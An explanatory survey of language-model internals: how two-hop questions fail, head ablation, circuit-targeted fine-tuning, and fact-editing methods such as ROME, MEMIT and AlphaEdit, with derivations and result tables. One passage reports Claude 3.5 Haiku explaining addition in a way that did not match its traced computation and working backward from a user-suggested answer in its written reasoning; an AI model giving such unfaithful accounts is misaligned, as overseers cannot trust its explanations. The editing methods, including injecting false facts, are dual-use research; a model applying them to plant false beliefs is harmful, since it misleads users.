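Timing matters because a transformer runs its layers once, in order, for each token. Suppose the weights that link the United States to Washington are in layer 20. If the model identifies the country at layer 15, layer 20 can use that result. If it doesn't identify the country until layer 31, layer 20 has already run, and the model may be unable to combine the two facts even though its weights store both.

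The logit lens alone can't show whether the model uses the first answer. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the residual stream at the last token, lowering the first answer's logit to the minimum across the vocabulary while keeping the other logits about the same. Doing this between layers 15 and 20 reduced the probability of the final answer, while erasing random tokens had almost no effect. The first answer therefore contributes to the final answer in the middle layers, at least on average.

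They also patched activations from a simpler prompt into the failed one. For the ORLAN question, the simpler prompt would be "The head of state of France is", which supplies the answer to the first hop. The probability of the right answer rose most when they replaced the attention output at the last token around layers 18 and 19, so attention heads at that depth seem to provide the information required for the second hop.

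### What written steps add

A model can avoid the timing problem by writing down the first answer. Once "France" is in the text, it enters the network at the first layer, so the second lookup can use every layer. This is one reason a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, helps with such questions. Each extra token requires another run of the network.

Dutta and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama 2 7B handles written reasoning about made-up categories, where it can't rely on memorized facts. They found that attention heads in roughly the first half of the network mainly move information between related items in the text, while the heads that write the answer are mostly in the second half. Several paths produce the answer in parallel, so a single head or block is unlikely to be responsible for the whole chain of reasoning.

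More recent experiments support part of this account in newer models. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) uses texts in which each line depends on an earlier "parent" line, so the model must follow a chain of references. The researchers first adapted Qwen3 8B to the task with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged. They then removed either ten heads that read from the parent line or ten random heads from the same layers.

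| Accuracy in Qwen3 8B | 8 lines | 12 lines | 16 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads present | 95% | 87% | 89% |
| Ten random heads removed | 94% | 79% | 83% |
| Ten parent-reading heads removed | 55% | 46% | 53% |

Because the random heads come from the same layers, the layers alone can't explain the result. Removing eight heads that read from lines further back lowered accuracy less, to between 65% and 79%. The researchers found a similar pattern in Ouro, a model that runs the same layers several times. Removing its three strongest parent-reading heads limited its reach to 8.5 lines after three passes, compared with a median of 15.4 for twenty random choices of heads.

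Training for reasoning may also create new specialized heads. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) tracks heads that join a model's math circuits during fine-tuning on worked solutions and during reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. With the heads that emerged from fine-tuning ablated, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B scored 0 on the 2024 AIME, a hard math competition, 5% on easier competition problems and 10% on the MATH benchmark. This suggests that the heads are necessary, but a collapse this severe could also mean that the model can no longer write coherent solutions.

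None of this shows that the written steps describe what the model computes. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries over. The researchers had traced the computation and found the two parallel paths instead. The model's training data includes many descriptions of how people add, but nothing in training requires its explanations to match its activations.

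In that case the explanation came after the answer, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it. The same researchers compared several such chains. When the model computed an easy square root, the traced computation matched the steps it had written. When a user suggested an answer to a problem involving the cosine of a large number, the model worked backward from the suggestion and wrote an intermediate value that would lead to it. A written step can therefore affect the answer without accurately showing how the model reached it. These are individual cases from one model, traced through an approximation of it, so they show that both kinds of chain exist but not how common each is.

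### Training only the parts that matter

If a few heads handle the operands, training only those heads might improve arithmetic without disturbing other abilities. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the 32 most important heads in Llama 2 7B, which hold about 1% of its weights. They trained these heads on four sets of math problems and compared the result with fine-tuning all the weights on the same data.

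| Accuracy of Llama 2 7B (%) | Before training | All weights trained | 32 heads trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.6 | 24.6 | 27.4 |
| AddSub | 30.5 | 53.7 | 50.6 |
| SingleEq | 65.4 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| SVAMP | 34.7 | 50.3 | 55.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 46.0 | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| CSQA (general questions) | 59.8 | 54.0 | 59.6 |

Training the 32 heads gave better results on three of the four math tests, avoided the loss of more than five points on both general tests, and was about three times as fast. The 13B model showed the same pattern. These gains are useful, but the experiment doesn't show that they came from choosing the right heads. Zhang and colleagues used random heads as a control when they ablated heads, but not when they trained them. They also didn't compare their method with LoRA, which also trains few weights.

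Their other results suggest that full fine-tuning may instead have worked poorly here. Training only the top eight heads raised GSM8K accuracy to 25.4%, slightly above full fine-tuning. Training the 32 heads plus every MLP block raised it to 29.2%, the best result, although MMLU fell to 43.9%. That run changed more than half of the model's weights, so restricting the update to a few important parts can't explain its advantage over full fine-tuning. Both methods used the same learning rate, and a rate that suits a few heads may be too high for the whole model.

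Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) included the missing controls in *ALPS*. They selected the 10% of attention heads whose weights differed most between a base model and a version already fine-tuned for the task. They then trained the base model again with the other heads frozen, and compared this with training all attention heads, no attention heads, a random 10% of heads, or a LoRA of similar size.

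| Accuracy (%) | All heads | No heads | Random 10% | LoRA | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 17.8 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 31.8 | 33.2 | 35.0 | 34.2 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 16.7 | 13.8 | 14.6 | 15.4 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 63.0 | 64.1 | 62.4 | 62.9 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 20.5 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 24.1 | 22.5 |

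The selected heads beat random ones in four of the six rows, and their average over all eight benchmarks, which also cover code and general tasks, was one to two points higher. But in all three models, freezing every attention head also beat training all of them on GSM8K, so much of the apparent benefit on that test comes from leaving most attention weights unchanged. The method also selects heads by changes in weights, so the results do not test heads found by patching.

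In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) located a circuit of 800 weight matrices that took part in arithmetic in Mistral 7B. They trained only those matrices, while also training the model to keep its performance on a set of science questions. For comparison, they trained 800 random matrices with the same balance between attention and MLP blocks. Training the circuit gave much better accuracy than full fine-tuning but was not clearly better than training the random matrices. Arithmetic accuracy never rose above its level before training, so in this setup even the better methods mainly limited the damage from training.

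*CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding and using circuits, reports a similar result on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The researchers trained 30% of the weights in Llama 3.2 3B on 500 examples, choosing them either by their importance in a circuit or at random. In the best case, the circuit-based choice scored 69.7%, against 66.7% for the random one. Over 16 combinations of models and selection methods, the average difference was −0.1 points. Both ways of choosing weights kept the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text between 11.6 and 14.1, close to its original 11.05, while full fine-tuning raised it to between 14.2 and 22.0. The protection came from freezing 70% of the weights, and it didn't matter much which 70%. Each run used a single random seed, so small differences mean little, but an average so close to zero makes a large benefit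 unlikely.

### Why a map of the untrained model may mislead

Ablation shows which components the model uses now, but fine-tuning needs the components that could learn to do the task better. Chen and colleagues argue that the two sets differ because circuits change during training. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B without freezing anything and searched for the circuit again at each step. The important connections changed considerably, and those among attention heads changed more than those among MLP blocks. If training would have shifted a calculation to heads outside the original circuit, freezing those heads prevents the shift.

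In the experiments on chains of references, for example, most of the heads in Ouro that attended several lines back after training had attended no further than the parent line before training. A search in the original model would have picked out the heads that attended most strongly to the parent line, but these attended less far back after training.

Other evidence suggests that the movement is limited. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) builds on work in which fine-tuning mostly strengthened existing circuits. Its method looks for the point where correct and incorrect solutions diverge, then locates the components behind the correct continuation and strengthens them. Both views may be right for different tasks. Chen and colleagues found less movement on tasks that a model had already mastered, although some circuits changed a lot even there. If so, localization would work best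 on tasks the model already does well, which have the least room for improvement.

One response is to locate the circuit after training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, found the new circuit, then returned to the original model and trained only that circuit's components. Accuracy rose substantially on both arithmetic and the science questions. Training a larger circuit taken from the original model also worked better than training randomly selected components, perhaps because the larger circuit included more of the components that mattered later. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) uses a related method, CircuitLoRA, which compares circuits before and after fine-tuning, selects the five layers that changed most, and gives their LoRA matrices a different size from the rest. The researchers report better accuracy for the number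 of trained weights on several kinds of arithmetic, averaged over five runs.

These results are better evidence that location can matter, but the procedure requires the full fine-tuning run that selective training is supposed to replace. It could still save computation if the results of one search were reused for many later runs.

*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tries to avoid the extra run by estimating what the weights will be after fine-tuning and searching for the circuit in that estimate. The experiments use arithmetic with two to seven digits and one to six steps. Controls include full fine-tuning, random selection and localization in the original model. The researchers report that the predicted circuit resembles the fully tuned model's circuit much more closely than one located in the original weights does. This supports the prediction, but a closer resemblance doesn't guarantee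 higher accuracy.

### Repairing a failed second hop

Li and colleagues used their finding about two-hop questions to change weights directly. Their method, CREME, edits the output matrix of the attention layers around the depth where patching helped most. It treats the matrix as a memory that returns a particular output vector for each input vector. For a failed question, the researchers record the input $k_*$ that reaches the matrix. They also run the simpler prompt that supplies the first answer, and record the output $v_*$ that the matrix produces there. The new matrix $\hat{W}$ has to satisfy

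$$\hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

while changing as little as possible for inputs sampled from Wikipedia. When the model next meets the failed question, attention should deliver roughly the same signal as it would if the prompt had named France.

The researchers first checked how often the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one it originally produced. In Llama 2 7B, this share rose from 59.5% to 87.5% on the prompts used for the edit, and from 35.7% to 52.9% on rephrased versions. In OpenAlpaca 3B, the figures rose from 58.0% to 95.3% and from 42.7% to 70.5%.

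This is a lenient test, because a third answer can still be more likely than either of the two being compared. When the researchers counted correct answers in Llama 2 7B, accuracy on rephrased questions rose from 6.3% to 18.3%. On questions that shared only the first hop, such as one about the official language of the same country, it rose from 29.9% to 38.3%. This second gain suggests that the edit did more than store one answer, but the model still failed on more than four-fifths of the rephrased questions.

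The location did matter here, since editing layer 19 worked far better than editing layers 5, 10, 23 or 29, which agrees with the patching experiment. Li and colleagues also compared CREME in OpenAlpaca 3B with ROME, a method that inserts a chosen answer into an MLP block. ROME did slightly better on the original prompts (98.0% against 95.3%) but worse on the rephrased ones (62.5% against 70.5%).

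To check for side effects, they measured whether the edited answer became more likely on unrelated two-hop questions. In Llama 2 7B, its probability rose by 86% on average, from a starting level of only 0.3%, whereas a competing method that injects the first answer into the residual stream raised it about 27-fold. This shows that the edited answer seldom spreads to other questions, but not whether the model still answers those questions correctly or keeps its other abilities after many successive edits.

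CREME also needs someone who knows the first answer to write the simpler prompt. An application that had that answer could ask the second question directly. The method would save effort only if one edit fixed many related questions, and so far edits transfer only modestly. Li and colleagues didn't compare CREME with the obvious alternative, prompting the model to write out both steps. They also tested only two models, with up to 7 billion parameters, and neither had been trained to reason at length before answering.

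### Making the written steps shorter

Models trained to reason often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and each token requires a run of the network. Engineers have tried to shorten this reasoning in two main ways. One is to steer the model with a vector derived by contrasting concise and wordy solutions. The other, token skipping, removes the less important tokens from example solutions and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so that it learns to write in a compressed style.

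Of the two methods, only steering uses the model's internals while it generates text. But a shorter chain of reasoning doesn't prove that the researchers have found where reasoning happens, because the direction they change in the activations could control length or style instead. Both methods also have to shorten the reasoning more than a simple instruction to be brief does, at equal accuracy and on both easy and difficult problems.

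The research on two-hop questions suggests which tokens are risky to remove from a chain of thought. In "ORLAN is a citizen of France, and the president of France is", most words could be removed with little harm, but "France" is the result of the first lookup and the input to the second. Without it, the model would again have to find the country early enough in its layers to use it. Phrases such as "let me check that again" usually hold no intermediate result, although they may lead the model to catch a mistake. Shortening a chain can therefore reduce accuracy on problems where the written steps hold intermediate results, even if accuracy stays the same on problems the model could solve in a single pass, and an average over mostly easy problems would hide that loss.

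## How is a stored fact rewritten?

CREME, the repair for two-hop questions, requires a weight matrix to return a chosen output for a chosen input. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) applies the same requirement to an MLP block. Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in 2022, together with causal tracing. To test whether the middle MLP blocks store facts, they edited one and checked how the model's output changed.

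An edit starts with a request, such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome". ROME and its successors use a method called locate-then-edit. The researcher uses localization to choose a weight matrix, then calculates new weights that produce the requested answer and change other outputs as little as possible.

### The output matrix as a memory

ROME changes the block's output matrix, $W$, and leaves its input matrix alone. The input to $W$ at a given token is the list of activations of all the block's neurons. Meng and colleagues call this list the key $k$ and the output $Wk$ the value. The neuron-by-neuron account uses these terms differently, giving each neuron its own key and value. Here the whole pattern of activity at the word "Tower" is one key, and its value is the vector that the block adds to the residual stream there.

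Suppose the columns of $K_0$ are the keys of everything the block already stores and the columns of $V_0$ are their values. ROME assumes that training has made $W$ the best least-squares fit between the two, so that no other matrix gives a smaller total squared error $\|WK_0 - V_0\|^2$. This is a simplification, because training minimizes errors in next-token predictions and not this quantity. The edit keeps the same goal and adds one strict requirement:

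$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K_0 - V_0\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The key $k_*$ stands for the subject. To find it, the researchers run the model on texts that end with the subject's name and record the neuron activations at the last token of the name. The activations depend slightly on the words before the name, so the researchers average them over about 50 short random openings.

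The value $v_*$ has to make the model give the new answer. No formula gives this value, so the researchers find it by gradient descent. They replace the block's output at "Tower" with a trial vector and adjust that vector to reduce a loss, keeping all the weights fixed. The loss has two terms, one that is low when the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome" and another that is low when its predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a" stay as they were.

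The second term is there because the key identifies the subject but not the relation, so a poorly chosen $v_*$ could replace everything the model associates with the tower.

### Solving for the new weights

Because $W$ is the best fit to the old pairs, it satisfies $WC = V_0K_0^\top$, where $C = K_0K_0^\top$. To add the requirement, introduce a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ and set the derivative of

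$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat W K_0 - V_0\|^2 - \Lambda^\top(\hat W k_* - v_*)$$

with respect to $\hat W$ to zero. This gives $\hat W C = V_0K_0^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$. Subtracting the equation for $W$ removes $V_0$ and leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, or $\hat W = W + \Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$. The last step is to choose $\Lambda$ so that $\hat W k_* = v_*$:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

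Nobody can list every key a model has learned, but the formula needs only $C$, the uncentered covariance of the keys (calculated without first subtracting the average key). Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text. An average over a sample is enough because multiplying $C$ by a constant doesn't change the formula's result.

The update is rank one, meaning that it is a column vector times a row vector. It therefore changes the output for every key by a multiple of the same vector, $r = v_* - Wk_*$, which is the change intended for the Eiffel Tower. Only the size and sign of that multiple depend on the key.

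### An example in two dimensions

Take a block with two neurons, and let

$$k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Then $C^{-1}k_* = (2/3, -1/3)$. Dividing this vector by its dot product with $k_*$, which is 2/3, gives $(1, -1/2)$, so the update adds $(x - y/2)\,r$ to the output for a key $(x, y)$. The table compares this with a simpler update that uses $k_*$ in place of $C^{-1}k_*$.

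| Key | Change with ROME | Change if the update ignores $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | $r$ | $r$ |
| (0, 1) | $-r/2$ | 0 |
| (1, 1) | $r/2$ | $r$ |
| (1, 2) | 0 | $r$ |

The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key, yet its output moves by half the intended change in the opposite direction. The key (1, 2) overlaps with the edited key, but its output doesn't change. How much a fact shifts therefore depends on the covariance as well as on how similar its key is to the edited one.

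ROME shifts the output at (0, 1) because this reduces the total squared disturbance to the unedited keys. Suppose the block stores only three keys, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which produce this $C$. The simpler update leaves the output at (0, 1) unchanged but shifts the output at (1, 1) by the full $\|r\|$, while ROME shifts each by half that amount. In units of $\|r\|^2$, the total squared disturbance is 1 for the simpler update and 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 for ROME, the smallest total of any update that meets the requirement.

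If (1, 1) is the key for the Louvre, an edit that raises "Rome" by 6 logits relative to "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower might raise it by about 3 for the Louvre. The model will still place the Louvre in Paris only if it preferred that answer by more than 3 logits before the edit. A real block has thousands of neurons, which leaves much more room to separate keys, but it also stores many more keys. The formula minimizes the average disturbance but doesn't protect any particular fact.

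### How researchers score an edit

Most papers on editing report these measures:

- Efficacy is the share of edits that succeed on the prompt used to make them.
- Generalization is the share that succeed on paraphrases of that prompt.
- Specificity, also called locality, is the share of prompts about other subjects that the model still answers as it should.
- Fluency measures how varied the model's text is. It averages the entropy $-\sum_k f(k)\log_2 f(k)$ of two-word and three-word sequences, where $f(k)$ is the frequency of a sequence. Text that repeats one word over and over has an entropy near zero.

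Some papers also measure consistency by comparing the vocabulary of the model's text about the edited subject with that of reference texts about subjects that really have the new property.

The two standard benchmarks apply these definitions differently. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME, has 21,919 records. Each specifies a false statement to which the model assigns a low probability before the edit, so an editor can't succeed just because the statement was already likely. Each record also has two paraphrased prompts and ten prompts about neighboring subjects that share the original answer. For an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, these subjects would be other sights in Paris.

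An edit passes on CounterFact if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. Li and colleagues first used the same lenient comparison for CREME.

zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is a set of questions and answers, and there the new answer has to be the model's top prediction. Its test of specificity is weak, because it asks about a randomly chosen fact, while damage is most likely among similar subjects. In the ROME experiments on GPT-2 XL, this score was 24.2% before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after it, whichever method the researchers used.

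### ROME's results

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, making one edit at a time. ROME's results are now dated, because the models it was tested on are from 2019 and 2021.

| GPT-2 XL, single edits | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 626.6 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 607.1 |
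| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 621.4 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 624.2 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 570.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 621.9 |

After fine-tuning of one layer, the model gave the new answer but also gave it for neighboring subjects. Limiting the weight changes prevented this, but the edit then failed on half of the paraphrases. MEND, which trains a separate network to predict weight changes, had both problems. Changing a few knowledge neurons barely altered the answers, which is further evidence against the idea that a handful of neurons hold a fact. Only ROME scored well on both generalization and specificity, and it did slightly better in GPT-J across 2,000 edits.

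The researchers also repeated the edit at different layers and tokens. The edit worked best at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. Generalization peaked at layer 18, close to the layer where causal tracing peaked.

Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with the limited form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text the more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent, a drawback that did not show up in the automatic scores.

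### MEMIT: thousands of edits at once

ROME handles one fact per calculation, and running it repeatedly soon damages the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, presented MEMIT, which inserts many facts in a single calculation. The keys and target values of the new facts form the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$, and the objective becomes

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|\hat W K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

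ROME's strict requirement has become a second error term, so MEMIT may miss a target slightly if hitting it would disturb too much else. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two objectives. The same algebra as before gives the update

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

Here $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over sampled text, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets the weight of the old facts. A typical value of $\lambda$ is 15,000.

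In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0 = C$ and one new fact, the update acts along (0.4, −0.2), the same direction as ROME's. However, the output for the edited key changes by only 40% of the intended amount, and the output for the key (0, 1) changes by −20% of that amount. If the old keys were given a tenth of the weight, the output for the edited key would change by 87% of the intended amount.

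MEMIT also divides the work among several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix tend to do less harm. In GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to the MLP blocks in layers 3 to 8. The procedure has two steps:

1. For each fact, gradient descent finds the residual stream vector that layer 8 should have at the last token of the subject's name in order to produce the new answer.
2. Starting at layer 3, the procedure updates one output matrix at a time. Layer 3 aims to supply a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 aims to supply the rest. After each layer the procedure runs the model again, because the update alters the keys in later layers.

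Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to make 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. It reached 98.9% efficacy, 88.6% generalization and 73.7% specificity. The unedited model's specificity was 83.5%, and fluency hardly changed after editing. In GPT-NeoX, MEMIT's efficacy, generalization and specificity were 97.2%, 82.2% and 70.8%.

ROME began to deteriorate after 32 successive edits. After 10,000, all three of its scores were close to 50%, about what a random choice between the old and new answers would give. Fine-tuning reached 99.4% efficacy, but the model's fluency score fell from 622 to 294, which means it mostly repeated itself.

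MEMIT took over seven hours to make the 10,000 edits, while fine-tuning took about half an hour. Much of MEMIT's time went into finding target vectors one after another, which a better implementation could do in parallel.

### AlphaEdit: updates that avoid the old keys

MEMIT is designed to make all the edits at once, but an organization that maintains a model would receive corrections over months. When edits are made sequentially, each one starts from weights that earlier edits have changed, and small disturbances add up.

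AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), is designed to prevent the disturbance instead of minimizing it. An update $\Delta$ leaves the old facts untouched if $\Delta K_0 = 0$, because then $(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$. Such an update lies in the left null space of $K_0$.

To find this space, Fang and colleagues collect keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts and compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue of zero is a direction that none of the sampled keys use. If the columns of $\hat U$ are these eigenvectors, the matrix $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$ removes every other direction from an update, and AlphaEdit solves

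$$\min_{\tilde\Delta}\ \|(W + \tilde\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\tilde\Delta P\|^2 + \|\tilde\Delta PK_p\|^2$$

The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the update small, and the third protects $K_p$, the keys of earlier edits. The old facts no longer need a term, because $P$ already protects them. The solution closely resembles MEMIT's:

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top P\left(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\right)^{-1}$$

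In the two-dimensional example, AlphaEdit could not make any edit. The eigenvalues of $C$ are 3 and 1, both nonzero, so the old keys span the whole space and $P$ is zero. If the block had a third neuron that was inactive for all the old keys but active for the Eiffel Tower, the Eiffel Tower's key would be (1, 0, 1) and the update could act on the third coordinate alone. Without the penalty on its size, this update would make the full change to the Eiffel Tower's output and leave the outputs for the old keys unchanged.

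Real models have few directions that the old keys never use, so Fang and colleagues count any eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero. The protection is therefore approximate even for the sampled facts, and it doesn't extend to facts whose keys use other directions. Their results after 2,000 CounterFact edits, made in batches of 100, show this.

| 2,000 sequential edits | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) | Fluency |
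|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 635.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 437.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 622.5 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 | 621.8 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 | 546.3 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 | 618.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 | 626.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 | 477.3 |
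| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 | 597.9 |

AlphaEdit beat MEMIT on every measure. Its efficacy was much higher only in Llama 3, since MEMIT already made nearly all the edits in GPT-J, but its specificity and fluency were higher in all three models. Even with AlphaEdit, specificity in Llama 3 was more than 21 points lower than before editing, so many neighboring facts still changed.

These results also predate 2025, but *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) obtained nearly the same efficacy, generalization and specificity with the original code. Its fluency and consistency scores didn't match the original ones. Llama 3's fluency score was already low before editing (568.7, compared with 569.5 after), so the mismatch probably comes from how the two teams computed the score.

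They then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance held through 3,000 edits, the most that Fang and colleagues had tried, and declined after about 5,000. *HiEdit* (2026) reports much worse results for AlphaEdit, with an efficacy of only 16.2% in Llama 3 8B and 15.8% in Gemma 2 9B on 8,000 zsRE edits made one at a time.

### Keeping later edits stable

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that the decline depends on whether the edits are made in sequence or all at once. In their tests on Llama 3 8B Instruct, sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 CounterFact edits, while a single calculation covering all the edits still worked at 10,000. They asked whether a sequential method could produce the same weights as the single calculation.

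They start from MEMIT's objective and give each term its own weight:

$$\lambda_1\|(W_0 + \Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \lambda_2\|(W_0 + \Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

Here $W_0$ is the matrix before any edits. The earlier methods, ROME and AlphaEdit, are extreme cases of one trade-off. As $\lambda_1$ grows without limit, the solution must satisfy the new facts exactly, as in ROME. As $\lambda_2$ grows without limit, the update must stay in the null space of the old keys, as in AlphaEdit.

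Suppose the model has received $j$ edits and its matrix is now $W_j$. The next edit has key $k$ and intended change $r$, measured from the output of the original model. After some rearranging, the update that Liu and colleagues derive is

$$W_{j+1} = W_j + \lambda_1\left[r - (W_j - W_0)k\right]k^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

The matrix $A_{j+1}$ equals $\lambda_2K_0K_0^\top$ plus a $\lambda_1kk^\top$ term for each edit so far, including the current one. The new element is the term subtracted inside the brackets, the change that earlier edits have already caused in this key's output. If they have moved the output by $0.3r$, the update aims for the remaining $0.7r$. Liu and colleagues describe methods such as AlphaEdit as adding all of $r$ to the edited model's current output, which in this case would aim for a total change of $1.3r$.

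They also derive upper limits on how large the weights can become. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, logarithmically for methods that protect earlier keys, such as AlphaEdit, and not at all for the new update. This ranking matches the order in which the methods fail, although a worst-case limit doesn't prove that large weights cause the failures.

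The method has to keep $W_0$ and $A$ in memory but not the individual past edits. Rounding errors can accumulate over a long sequence of edits and move the weights away from the single-calculation solution. Because the method is meant to match MEMIT's result for a single large batch, it can't be expected to avoid the loss of specificity that MEMIT shows on such batches.

Other editors, including RLEdit and UltraEdit, choose the target without searching for $v_*$ by repeated gradient descent. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, which shows how that output should change to make the new answer more likely, and derive the weight update from it. UltraEdit does this with a least-squares formula that penalizes large updates, and RLEdit first passes the gradients through an auxiliary network. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) treats both, along with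 AlphaEdit, as representative of current practice.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, attribute the stability of both methods to a shared step. Before calculating an update, the methods subtract a running average from the keys and gradients and divide by a running standard deviation, both taken over all edits so far. When the researchers removed this step in tests of 20,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, performance collapsed. They also found that the second half of a sequence of edits went better with the first half applied beforehand than without it, because the earlier edits had made the running statistics more accurate.

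Ma and colleagues' method, StableEdit, therefore begins with warm-up edits. It also replaces the separate scaling of each dimension with full whitening, which removes correlations between dimensions too. They prove that the updates then stay bounded in size and interfere less and less with one another if the distribution of gradients changes more and more slowly as edits accumulate. They can't observe that distribution directly, but their running estimates of it stabilized in several models.

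## Does knowing the location make edits work, and do the edits hold up?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers ROME and MEMIT edit, and on average ROME's edits generalized best near the layer where tracing effects peaked. But the peak layer varies from fact to fact, and if tracing shows where the model stores a fact, editing layer 6 should work best for facts whose tracing effects peak there.

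### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact through the model's 28 layers, restoring five MLP outputs at a time. Many traces peaked outside the early-to-middle layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

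They then used ROME to edit each fact separately at nine different layers. If $p$ is the probability of the new answer before the edit and $p'$ its probability afterward, their rewrite score is

$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

A score of 100% means that the edit raised the probability of the new answer to 100%. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, facts with stronger traces tended to have slightly lower scores (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

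In a regression analysis, the layer ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variation in scores on its own ($R^2 = 0.947$), while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the tracing effect added 0.1 percentage points to what the layer already explained.

ROME worked almost everywhere except in the last layer, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Paraphrased prompts are a harder test with more room for differences. On those prompts, the layer accounted for 27.9% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 30.3%. Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with zsRE questions and with a localization method that sets activations to zero. Tracing predicted no better for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers.

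### Other versions of the editing problem

Tracing measures how the model recovers an old answer, so it might be a poor guide to inserting a new one but still help with other changes. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four variants of the editing task, each closer to tracing in some respect. They repeated the regressions with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning that limits weight changes.

| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | ROME: variation explained by layer, then by layer and tracing (%) | Fine-tuning five layers: the same (%) |
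|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Produce a new, false answer | 94.7, 94.8 | 77.5, 77.7 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 29.4, 31.0 | 75.1, 75.2 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 85.7, 85.8 | 69.8, 70.0 |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 88.0, 88.0 | 42.4, 43.6 |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer although noise hides the subject | 42.2, 42.5 | 63.4, 66.6 |

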